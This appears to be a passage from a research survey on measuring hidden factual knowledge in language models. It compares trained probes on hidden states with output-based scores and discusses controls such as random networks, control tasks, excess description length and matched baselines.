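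The evidence for a shared signal of truth is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements in Llama 3.1 8B generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. This suggests that the statements and exam questions share a signal, though that signal could be confidence rather than truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common probes did not give a reliable direction for truth that transferred between settings. They also found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false, which a probe with only two labels would miss.

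The work of Marty and colleagues suggests a further check. If confidence is the easier signal to learn, a probe trained on few labels will probably rely on it until the training set is large enough to justify learning something more complicated. Researchers could calculate K for the probe at each training size. If the bits needed per label fell quickly while K stayed near chance, the early drop would have come from something other than telling right answers from wrong ones.

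A long code doesn't show that facts are missing either. A model might represent correctness differently for each kind of fact. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compare learning separate concepts to collecting coupons. If there are m equally common concepts, it takes on average

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

random examples to see each at least once. That is about eight questions for the four relations in *Inside-Out*, and about 91 for all 24 relations in the original dataset. If every fact had its own form, no number of labels for other facts would help, and the code would stay long even though the model had stored them all.

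Code length can also hide rare cases because it is a sum over all labels. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule that saves 1 bit on a small share of examples saves only that share of a bit on average. For example, if the hidden states saved a full bit per label on the 7.2% of *Inside-Out* questions where the probe ranked the answers perfectly but sampling found no correct one, the average saving would be about 0.07 bits per label, which a small difference in how quickly the probe learned could easily hide.

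## Telling whether a test draws out knowledge or teaches it

Many tests of a model's knowledge include a trained part, which may be a prompt, a probe or the model itself after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). The training uses questions with known answers, so it can supply the knowledge that the test then seems to find. A wrong answer can become right through elicitation, which draws out knowledge the model already holds, or through teaching, which supplies new knowledge.

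To avoid counting knowledge that the test itself taught, researchers usually test on facts they left out of training. For example, you can't work out where John Donne was born from the fact that Dante was born in Florence. But facts of the same kind share patterns, and a trained prompt or probe can use those patterns to get many answers right.

### Trained prompts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much this matters on LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark. Other researchers had already raised BERT's score by using training facts to find better prompts. LPAQA collected and paraphrased sentences and kept those that worked best as prompts. AutoPrompt searched for any string of tokens that made the right answers more probable. Its prompt for citizenship included "badminton pieces internationally representing __".

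Zhong and colleagues' method, OptiPrompt, replaces the word vectors of a prompt with a few trained vectors, while BERT's own parameters stay fixed. They trained the vectors on 800 facts per relation, none of them in LAMA. BERT-base got 31.1% of LAMA's facts right with handwritten prompts and 48.6% with trained vectors.

To see whether the extra facts came from BERT, they first tried to predict the answers without a language model. Always guessing the relation's most common answer in the training data was right 17.3% of the time. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name was right 24.6% of the time. On manufacturers it reached 62.0%, because it learned from the training data that, for example, products with "BMW" in their names are made by BMW.

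They then trained prompts for a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which can't have stored any facts. On a slightly smaller version of LAMA, OptiPrompt got 50.8% right with the real BERT and 19.9% with the random network. They also fine-tuned the random network directly, to estimate how many answers the training data could reveal. The table shows the results for six relations.

| Relation | BERT, handwritten prompt | BERT, trained prompt | Random network, fine-tuned |
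|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Region where a place is located | 23.3% | 41.4% | 0.6% |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0% | 47.1% | 10.1% |
| Manufacturer | 85.5% | 87.3% | 70.2% |
| Record label | 9.6% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| Position held | 8.0% | 42.8% | 30.4% |

The gain for regions probably comes from elicitation, since the random network learned almost nothing from the same data. Most of the gain for citizenship probably comes from elicitation too. The handwritten prompt, "is __ citizen", fits adjectives such as "Danish", but LAMA's answers are country names. Changing the wording to "is a citizen of __" raised the score from 0% to 41.5%.

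The gain on questions about record labels looks more like teaching. A single label is the answer to 37.5% of them, and the random network scored exactly 37.5% by always giving that label. Training the prompt didn't help with capitals, where the training data reveals nothing.

### How much of the gain is real

Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact is easy if the simple classifier predicted it, or if BERT predicted it when fine-tuned after all its parameters, or only its word vectors, had been randomised. The rest are hard. Subtracting the random network's score from BERT's would not give the number of stored facts, because BERT may have stored some facts that are also easy to guess.

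| Facts | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All (34,039) | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 27 points on easy facts and 2 on hard ones, so most of its advantage could come from the training data. OptiPrompt beats them by 34 points on easy facts and 9 on hard ones, and the 9-point gain is better evidence that BERT stores more than the handwritten prompts reveal. However, Zhong and colleagues warn that the hard facts may still be predictable from the training data in ways their three models missed.

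A control with a random network can also understate what a trained prompt learns, because a prompt can exploit more in a trained model, including ways to elicit one common answer. AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random network, but with the real BERT it found prompts for six relations that produce the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated __", produces "bishop" for everyone.

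Even a natural-looking prompt can favor certain answers. Changing "has the position of __" to LPAQA's "has the position of a __" raised BERT's share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people were bishops. Boxi Cao and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the success of such prompts came from fitting the benchmark's typical answers.

The random network is still useful for comparing models. With trained prompts, BERT-large scored 1.9 points higher than BERT-base, but its random version scored slightly lower than BERT-base's. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger model stores 1 or 2% more of the facts, since it doesn't seem to learn better from the training data.

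### Control tasks

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a different check for probes, called a control task. It keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with random ones, which a probe can only memorise. The random word tags that Voita and Titov used are an example. The probe's selectivity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task but can't easily memorise arbitrary labels. The accuracies that Voita and Titov reported for ELMo give a selectivity of −2.6 points at layer 0, 5.6 at layer 1 and 7.9 at layer 2. By this measure layer 2 is best, although layer 1 had slightly higher accuracy on the real tags and needed fewer bits to learn them. Layer 2's selectivity is higher only because the random tags are harder to memorise from it. Its hidden states perhaps make individual words harder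 to identify, which would explain the difficulty.

Control tasks need some adjustment before they can test factual probes. Random tags work for parts of speech because the same words appear in training and testing. If every question is about a different fact, random labels for the training questions don't help predict the labels for the test questions, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal would score about 50% on a balanced control test. Its selectivity would just be its accuracy on the real task minus 50 points. A better control would attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the company named in the answer.

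Random labels also remove the real patterns in the data. A probe that fails to memorise random labels could still learn from the real data that one record company is usually the right answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore randomised the network instead of the labels, which preserves most of the link between names and answers.

One could run the same control on the probe in *Inside-Out* by training it on the hidden states of a Gemma 2 with random parameters. If the probe still ranked correct answers above wrong ones more than half the time, its success would come from something other than stored facts. For example, it might detect from a random network's hidden states that "Volvo Buses" repeats a word from the question about the Volvo B58.

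### Keeping training and test facts apart

Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in their test out of the probe's training data, so the probe can't learn those facts from training, but it can still learn what a right answer usually looks like. Zhong and colleagues also used training facts separate from LAMA's, and their simple classifier still got a quarter of the answers right.

*Inside-Out* reduces this problem with some of its other filters. It excludes relations with few possible answers and questions that contain the gold answer, which would remove a case like "Who makes the BMW M Coupe?". But the same manufacturers and record labels still recur across questions. If one label is usually correct in the training pairs, a probe can learn to score it highly for any artist. This could raise K, because a popular label is often the right answer. It could also lower K, because a model that doesn't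 know the answer is likely to guess a popular label, which will therefore often be among the distractors.

A stricter split would also separate the answers, so that no company in the training set appears as a candidate in the test. This would stop a probe from learning which companies are usually the correct answer, but it could still learn which style of name usually is. It would also leave fewer usable questions, because a few large companies account for many of the facts.

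As another check, which needs no new training, researchers could keep the candidate answers to a question but replace the artist's name with an unrelated artist's, then calculate K with the original labels. Any ranking ability that remained would reflect the answers' general plausibility, whether the probe learned this from its training data or the model already held it.

### Measuring how much the training supplied

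All these controls look for particular ways in which training could supply the answer. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much the training supplied in total. Their excess description length, or EDL, starts from the prequential code length, the sum of a predictor's losses on each label before training on it. They then subtract what the same number of new labels would cost with the final predictor:

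EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training label and L_test is the final predictor's average loss on test examples. Suppose the losses on four training labels are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits. The code length is 5 bits, and encoding four new labels with the final predictor would take 2 bits, so the EDL is 3 bits. The first label contributes 2.5 of those bits, the difference between its loss of 3 bits and the final test loss of 0.5.

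The predictor can be a probe or a whole language model being fine-tuned. A large improvement from few bits suggests that the ability was mostly there already, but if the predictor needs many bits, the training probably supplied the ability.

EDL should not be negative if it measures information gained. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is at least zero under two conditions:

- The training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
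- No training step is expected to increase the loss on new examples.

The second condition can fail if the learning rate is too high, or if training runs so long that the predictor memorises its examples and does worse on new ones. If overfitting raised the final test loss in the example to 1.5 bits, the EDL would be 5 − 6 = −1 bit. Single measurements can also fall slightly below zero by chance.

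### Four simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use simplified examples to show what EDL captures. Four of them bear directly on tests of knowledge.

**Random labels.** If each label is a fair coin toss, a sensible predictor gives both outcomes equal probability. Its loss stays at 1 bit per label, so the EDL is zero however long training lasts. Random labels are therefore a useful check on the measurement, although a predictor that overfits them can assign high probability to wrong labels on new examples and have a negative EDL.

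**A single informative example.** Suppose a model gives equal probability to eight possible rules for a task. On one input, seven of the rules give the answer "no" and one gives "yes", and the right answer is "yes". The model gave "yes" a probability of 1/8, so encoding the label takes 3 bits. The label also identifies the right rule, and if the model then makes no more mistakes, the EDL is 3 bits.

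A yes-or-no label can supply more than 1 bit, but only when the answer is a surprise. Here, "no" would have supplied about 0.2 bits, and the average over both outcomes is 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues state a limit of 1 bit for any single two-valued label, but this holds only on average. Their example still explains how a little training can have a large effect. A model that already has several ways of doing a task may need only one training example to show which is wanted.

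A rule that helps on only a few inputs adds little to EDL and reduces the code length only slightly. Learning who makes the B58 might save one bit on that question, but over a test of 2,000 different questions, that averages to only 0.0005 bits per question.

EDL counts only information that helps with the test examples, so it can be low even when a model has learned new facts. If researchers fine-tune a model on 2,000 new facts and test it on 2,000 unrelated ones, the model may learn all the new facts, yet its test loss may hardly change and its EDL could be close to zero. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if performance on the test examples has also improved.

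**Format.** A model may know the answer but not the form the test requires, as seems to have happened with BERT on the citizenship questions. Models learn a format quickly, and doing so can distort the early part of the EDL curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. That works when the format is an added phrase like "The answer is", but not when the answer itself has a special style, like the names that *Inside-Out* takes from a database.

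### A rising or falling curve

EDL alone is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. If training draws out knowledge the model already has, EDL per example should fall steadily, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. If training teaches the model something new, it may rise first, because a model has to see several parts of a task before it can do well on new examples.

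They derive the rising curve for a task made of K separate concepts, where K is just a count here and not the ranking measure. The model does badly on a concept until it has seen one example of it, and then saves Δ bits on every later example. After n random examples,

EDL per example ≈ (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

This is near zero when n, the number of examples, is small. It peaks at about 0.3Δ when n is about 1.8 times K, the number of concepts, and then falls. If each of the 24 relations in the dataset used in *Inside-Out* were one concept, the peak would come at about 43 examples. Researchers who started with 100 examples would see only the falling part of the curve and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

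### The companion experiments

Donoway and colleagues summarise a companion study that tested these predictions on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. As the amount of data grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to almost zero.

The most convincing experiment changed what models knew beforehand. The researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured EDL on a task that used it. This preparation made the task look like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The researchers knew that the models had the skill because they had taught it to them, but they can rarely be this sure about knowledge from pretraining.

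The companion is probably *Bits That Count*, which uses EDL to study the same question. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, and that a single example can sometimes be enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Most of these depend on general skills, so the results may not apply to individual facts, such as who makes a particular bus.

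*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance that a pretrained model was missing. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, which leaves little room for teaching a complicated skill.

But a few bits are enough to teach a shortcut. Suppose one record label is the answer to 37.5% of questions and a model initially gives it a probability of 1%. Encoding the label takes 6.6 bits the first time it is the right answer. If that one example raised the probability to 37.5%, encoding it again would take 1.4 bits. The model could go from almost no right answers to more than a third with an excess of about 5 bits, without using anything it knows about the artists. This would look like elicitation if we measured only EDL.

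A control with random parameters could expose this shortcut, because a random network can learn the common answer too. The two methods are therefore stronger together. If a probe needs few labels to rank the answers to new questions correctly, but fails on a random network given the same training, it would be hard to explain the result by what the labels taught.

### A gradient with two recognisable ends

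EDL is measured in bits, and its definition sets no point where elicitation becomes teaching. The clearest division between the two in the companion results comes from fine-tuning only a small set of parameters. This starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. Donoway and colleagues think a gap this large points to a fundamental difference, but they leave open why these thresholds occur and what their exact values are.

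The gap may be so clear partly because the experiments compare skills a model has with skills it lacks. A model that had learned half the multiplication table, or had read a fact only twice, could fall anywhere in between. *Bits That Count* allows for such mixtures, since it treats EDL as a sign of which kind of learning predominates.

The EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a lower learning rate changed the four losses from 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the final test loss stayed at 0.5, the EDL would rise from 3 bits to 4.5, although the model knew exactly as much at the start. A cutoff is therefore useful only for a fixed training procedure, and researchers would have to set it by running that procedure on models known to have or lack the knowledge.

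## Comparing internal and external knowledge on one scale

Hidden knowledge is the difference between two measurements of the same model, only one of which uses hidden states. Any other difference between the two measurements can create a gap by itself. Suppose a probe correctly judges 80% of a balanced set of right and wrong answers, while the model answers only 21% of the questions correctly. The 59-point gap does not measure hidden knowledge, because judging the answers by coin toss would score 50%, which is already 29 points above the model's score.

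A fair comparison measures internal and external knowledge with the same facts, candidate answers and labels. Otherwise, one measurement may get easier questions, easier distractors or more generous grading. Both should also use the same metric, since average probability, accuracy and the share of correctly ranked pairs have different chance levels. Finally, both should get the same supervision. If researchers train only one score on labelled answers, some of the difference may come from the labels.

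### The test in *Inside-Out*

Gekhman and colleagues use the same questions, candidates and labels for every scoring function, and they summarise each function by its average K, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. They count a model as having hidden knowledge of n facts if an internal score T meets this condition:

(1/n) × sum of K(fact; T) > max over external scores S of [(1/n) × sum of K(fact; S)] + Δ.

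The internal score must beat every external score by more than a margin Δ, to exclude differences due to chance. Researchers average each external score over the whole dataset before taking the maximum, so they can't pick the best one separately for each question.

The study applied this test to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on the four relations, with 400 to 448 questions for each of the 12 model-relation combinations. To set Δ, the researchers randomly split each combination's questions into 50 groups, calculated K for each group under both scores, and required the difference between them to be significant in a paired t-test (p < 0.05).

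The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations, on both K and the all-or-nothing K*. For K, the average gap was 40% of the external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral if the average weights the three models equally.

These percentages express the difference between internal and external K relative to external K, so they don't mean that the models know 40% more facts than they express. If external K is 0.60 and internal K is 0.84, the relative gap is 40%. The same difference of 0.24 would be a 60% gap if external K were 0.40. A model with a low external score can therefore have a larger relative gap than another model even if the absolute difference between its two scores is no larger.

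The prompt may have lowered Gemma's external score. Gemma 2 doesn't accept a separate system prompt, so when the researchers asked it questions, they first joined the system and user prompts into one. This didn't work well enough, so they wrote a new prompt. But they used a joined prompt when they asked Gemma to judge answers for P(True), its best external score. If that prompt also worked poorly, part of the 57% gap comes from the prompt.

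### Three untrained scores against a trained probe

Gekhman and colleagues point out that one good internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists. The external side is harder to test because the condition covers every external score. They estimated external knowledge with three scores: the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability and P(True).

No model could pass the test if it were taken literally, because "every external score" includes arbitrary formulas that happen to turn the output probabilities into the right ranking for this dataset. Researchers have to limit the external functions to a reasonable class, much as the definition of usable information limits the observer, though a class of three untrained functions is very small.

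The researchers attribute Llama's small gap to P(True), the best of the three external scores. The probe's lead over the other two is much larger for Llama, so a fourth external score might shrink the gap again.

The clearest mismatch is in supervision, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions while the external scores had no training. A closer match to the probe would be a classifier trained on the same labelled answers but given only external signals, such as the three scores and the answer's length.

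A classifier trained on the three external scores would not necessarily match the internal score. On the Volvo B58 question, none of the external scores ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW Group", so a weighted sum with positive weights can't either. Training could still help on other questions, where the scores are wrong in different ways.

Kumaran and colleagues come closer to matched supervision in their study of how Gemma 3 27B checks its answers to trivia questions. They compared a probe with a logistic regression fitted to three external signals: the answer's log probability, the model's stated confidence, and how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" when checking the answer. The probe predicted whether the model would change a wrong answer with an AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.901 for the regression. The probe's lead was clearer in predicting whether the new answer would be right, where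 the regression did no better than chance.

A few external signals thus contained most of what the probe could use for the first task and nothing useful for the second. This suggests that the gap between internal and external scores depends on what one is trying to predict. Neither task is the same as ranking candidates, so these results can't be used to estimate how large the gap in *Inside-Out* would be with a trained external score.

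### A verdict lost at the threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* looks for where a correct judgement gets lost between the hidden states and the answer. In its logic test, a model must answer YES or NO when asked whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The test has 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, with one valid and one invalid conclusion per area, for a total of 1,200 conclusions.

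Restricting the answer to one word keeps its length and style from revealing whether it is right. The researchers trained each probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every structure.

If the model has to choose between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the logit margin,

m = raw score for YES − raw score for NO.

The model answers YES if the margin m is above zero. The margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, like the sum a linear probe computes, but the margin's weights come from the model instead of from training on labelled conclusions.

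Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so its answers have an AUC of 0.500. The margins have an AUC of 0.887, and the probe has an AUC of 0.964. The margins were usually higher for valid conclusions, but all of them were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it.

The researchers then moved the threshold so that the answer was YES only when m exceeded about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They fitted the threshold without using the structure being tested. They got the same accuracy without labels by setting the threshold at the median margin, since they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so moving the threshold closed 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe.

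The table shows how this changed in larger versions of Qwen3. The probe's advantage comes from unrounded values.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
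| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's lower accuracy on free answers has a different cause. In 113 of its 1,200 responses, it wrote neither YES nor NO. Anyone comparing those responses with the probe would mistake what was mostly a failure to follow the format for a gap in knowledge.

Prompting can also move the threshold. Giving the 0.6B model four worked examples reduced the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%. The AUC of the margins rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly stopped the model from always answering YES and did little to improve how it ranked the conclusions.

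The probe's advantage over the margins shrinks partly because of a ceiling effect. At 0.6B, the margins' AUC was 0.113 short of perfect, and the probe recovered 0.076 of that gap, or about two thirds. At 8B, the gap was only 0.020, and the probe recovered 0.008, or 40%. The drop from 0.076 to 0.008 therefore exaggerates how much less the probe could add in the larger model.

In a second task, the gap was larger where the model was only partly successful. Qwen3-0.6B had to check where an ant would end up after moving around a grid. With two or three moves, the margins had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704, a gap of about 0.118. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. Factual questions that a model usually gets wrong might be more like the short ant problems than the logic problems that the 8B model has almost mastered.

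### What a threshold can't explain

The threshold result doesn't apply to rankings. K depends only on the order of the scores for each question, so adding a constant to those scores doesn't change K, even if the constant differs between questions. A misplaced threshold can make a model accept or reject every answer, but it can't lower K.

Gekhman and colleagues had already included the logit margin among their external scores. Their formula for P(True) uses the plain probability of one token, but in the experiments they compared only the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect". This version always rises with the logit margin between those tokens, so the two rank answers identically, apart from ties caused by rounding. The 40% gap therefore remains even with the logit margin counted among the external scores. It corresponds to the step from 0.887 to 0.964 in the logic test, not to the much larger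 step from 0.500.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* claims that most hidden knowledge is already in the raw output scores. This is well supported for gaps between a probe and a model's YES or NO answers on the paper's logic test, but it doesn't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*.

The logic test also requires no factual recall, because the premises are in the prompt. A model could be good at turning logical judgements into output scores but bad at doing this with obscure facts. The problems are synthetic, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters.

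Even the remaining gaps aren't on the same scale, because the logic test pools all its conclusions into one AUC, while K compares answers only within a question. If some subjects raise the margins of both valid and invalid conclusions, part of the probe's 0.076 lead could disappear under K.

One result from the logic study might help explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, using "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margins had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model could tell the conclusions apart almost perfectly but gave the letters the opposite meanings, an error that no choice of threshold could correct.

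Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) prompt also uses letters, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Their models can't have reversed the letters throughout, since P(True) was the best external score, but a weaker confusion between the letters could have lowered its K. An easy way to check would be to ask for "yes" or "no" instead.

### Predicting correctness from the text alone

A trained probe can also succeed by detecting something visible in the text. The logic researchers found a clear case of this when they let models write their own conclusions. They compared a probe with a classifier trained on ten visible features of each answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With keyword labels, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe had 0.856. When two language-model judges labelled a 4B model's answers under a strict standard, the classifier had an AUC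 of 0.947 and the probe had 0.818.

The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their wrong answers tended to be recognizable from the text. Adding hidden states to the visible features didn't improve the predictions, so the probe's success was no evidence that the hidden states contained anything more, though they may have.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found the same problem when choosing between finished answers. Kirin sampled four answers to each synthetic logic question from a looped model, which runs its layers several times on each token. On 39 test questions where the sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, a probe picked a right answer 34 times, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. But a classifier that saw only the answer's length and whether it looked complete picked a right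 answer 35 times.

In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one response contained no readable answer, and avoiding it was often enough to pick a correct response. Kirin therefore built a second set in which all four responses gave an answer. In this set, the probe picked a correct response in 27 of 32 groups, compared with 24 using the visible features and an average of 20.7 expected from random choice. The probe may have a real advantage over the visible features, but a difference of three groups is too small to confirm it.

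Short factual answers contain fewer clues of this kind because names are rarely left incomplete. They can still differ in length, style and, as in the B58 example, the number of words they share with the question. None of the three external scores in *Inside-Out* tests for such clues directly, because all three depend on the model's own output.

A question's difficulty can also predict correctness. In another of Kirin's tests, a probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. On 1,164 harder questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.683. A baseline that used token probabilities and facts about the question, such as the number of rules it contained, reached 0.681. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement included zero.

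Question difficulty can't explain a probe's success at ranking answers to the same question, because it is the same for every answer. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong response to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. However, a simple classifier based on which words appeared in the same text reached 75%. Even with K, researchers need to check whether an answer's wording alone could be used to tell if it is right.

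### Reading another model's hidden states

A stricter baseline is a probe on a different model's hidden states. If Llama's hidden states predict Gemma's success as well as Gemma's own do, the probe may be using information that any similar model would extract from the question.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own internal states predict its success better than other models' states do. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Their probes used the states produced by each question, before the model had answered, to predict whether its answer would be right. On the full sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. Gemma's did better on the factual questions, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success.

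Part of the probes' signal came from what the question was about. The researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained new probes on these lists. On the factual sets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. A model's familiarity with the things in a question seems to predict much of its success.

Any two models were also both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe on Llama's states could therefore predict Gemma's success by detecting whether Llama knew the answer. To remove this shortcut, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

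On these questions, each model's own states predicted its success better than the other models' states did, for all three models and all three factual sets. They had no such advantage for maths. The researchers suggest that remembering a fact depends on the particular model, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mainly on the problem. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits this explanation.

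The advantage was small. When the comparison added the larger Qwen3-32B as another source of hidden states, the three original models' own probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers. Those probes' AUCs, inferred from the reported figures, were only about 0.50 to 0.57. At the best layer, the lead was 0.03 to 0.08.

The test also puts probes on other models' states at a disadvantage. A probe that predicts Gemma's success from Llama's states learns that signs of Llama's success usually go with Gemma's success. On questions where exactly one of the two is right, those signs indicate that Gemma is wrong. This could make the advantage of a model's own states look larger than it is. But it can only happen if Llama's states contain information about Llama's own success, so it doesn't undermine the claim that hidden states contain some model-specific information about facts.

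*Masked by Consensus* supports the idea that factual signals are specific to each model. However, its probes take only the question as input, so they can't rank candidate answers or show that hidden states indicate which one is right.

### A matched comparison

None of these studies has every part of a fair test. *Inside-Out* uses factual questions and ranks the answers to each question, but its external scores are untrained. The logic study and Kirin's study have stronger baselines but use synthetic problems. *Masked by Consensus* compares models but doesn't rank answers.

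A combined test would keep the questions, candidates, labels and K from *Inside-Out* and train every competitor on the same 2,000 questions as the probe:

| Competitor | What it can use | What a win for the probe would make less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Answer probability, length, and logit margins from several prompts | The gap comes from the labels or from one poor prompt |
| Text classifier | Style, words shared with the question, and how often a name is a right answer in training | The probe detects visible features of the answer |
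| Probe on another model | That model's hidden states for the same questions and candidates | Any similar model would give the same ranking |

The main comparison would then be between a classifier that uses all the output and text features and one that also uses the hidden states. If adding the hidden states raised average K on new questions by more than Δ, the classifier would be getting information from them that it could not extract from the other features.

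Kirin found that compressing 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few other features left the other features with almost no weight, so the combined classifier behaved like the probe alone. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the other features avoided this.

The probe on another model is harder to interpret, because that model may know more. In the logic test, a probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 0.990, while a probe on Qwen3-0.6B's own states scored 0.964 on the same conclusions. Phi's higher score doesn't show that Qwen3-0.6B lacked the information. Similarly, if a probe on Llama's states ranked "Volvo Buses" first, Llama might just know who makes the B58. A higher score from Gemma's own states would be informative, but equal scores would not rule out hidden knowledge in either model.

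The candidate answers would also have to come from both models. Answers sampled only from Gemma include the mistakes Gemma is most likely to make, which Llama's probe might reject more easily. Pooling the samples would give each probe some wrong answers that its own model tends to produce.

Adding the output and text classifiers would cost little, because they could reuse the original study's samples, labels and scores.

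## How the choice of definition changes the measured gap

The same scores for the six Volvo B58 candidates can give a large, zero, or negative hidden-knowledge gap, depending on how researchers define knowledge.

### One question, many verdicts

In the table, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both count as correct unless otherwise noted. The last column shows whether Gemma 2 would count as having hidden knowledge of the fact.

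| Definition | Outputs | Probe | Hidden knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top answer is correct | No, "BMW" is most probable | Yes, "Volvo Buses" | Yes |
| A correct answer appears in 10 samples | 11% chance | Ranks a correct answer first | Probably |
| A correct answer appears in 100 samples | 70% chance | Ranks a correct answer first | Probably not |
| A correct answer appears in 1,000 samples | Over 99.99% chance | Ranks a correct answer first | No |
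| Both correct answers score above 0.5 | Yes, with P(True) | No | No, the outputs do better |
| Candidates judged correctly with a cutoff of 0.5 | 4 of 6, with P(True) | 4 of 6 | No |
| K, compared with P(True) | 0.625 | 1 | Yes, by 0.375 |
| The same, with half credit for ties | 0.6875 | 1 | Yes, by 0.3125 |
| K, compared with plain probability | 0.375 | 1 | Yes, by 0.625 |
| K* | 0 for every external score | 1 | Yes, by 1 |
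| K without the added answer, "Volvo Buses" | 0.75, with plain probability | 1 | Yes, by 0.25 |
| K if only "Volvo Buses" is correct | 0.8, with P(True) | 1 | Yes, by 0.2 |

The sampling rows use the probability of "Volvo", 0.012, so the verdict flips with the number of samples although the model stays the same.

The cutoff changes the result even more. P(True) accepts both correct answers and two wrong ones, "BMW" and "BMW Group", while the probe rejects all six candidates. Each classifies four of the six correctly. But averaging the accuracy on correct answers with the accuracy on wrong answers gives P(True) 75% and the probe 50%, so the outputs seem to contain more knowledge than the hidden states. With a cutoff of 0.07, the probe would classify all six correctly, but nobody could have known to choose that cutoff without seeing the labels.

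Removing "Volvo Buses" changes which external score is best. K rises from 0.375 to 0.75 for plain probability, which ranked that answer last, and falls from 0.625 to 0.5 for P(True), which ranked it tied for first.

Researchers can also define a gap without deciding which score is right. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025) studies the gap between the answers a model generates and those it accepts when asked to judge them. Earlier work checked only whether a model accepts its own top answers. By that test, Gemma 2 has no gap on the B58 question, because it gives "BMW" a P(True) of 0.941. *RankAlign* instead correlates the generation and judgment scores across all the candidate answers.

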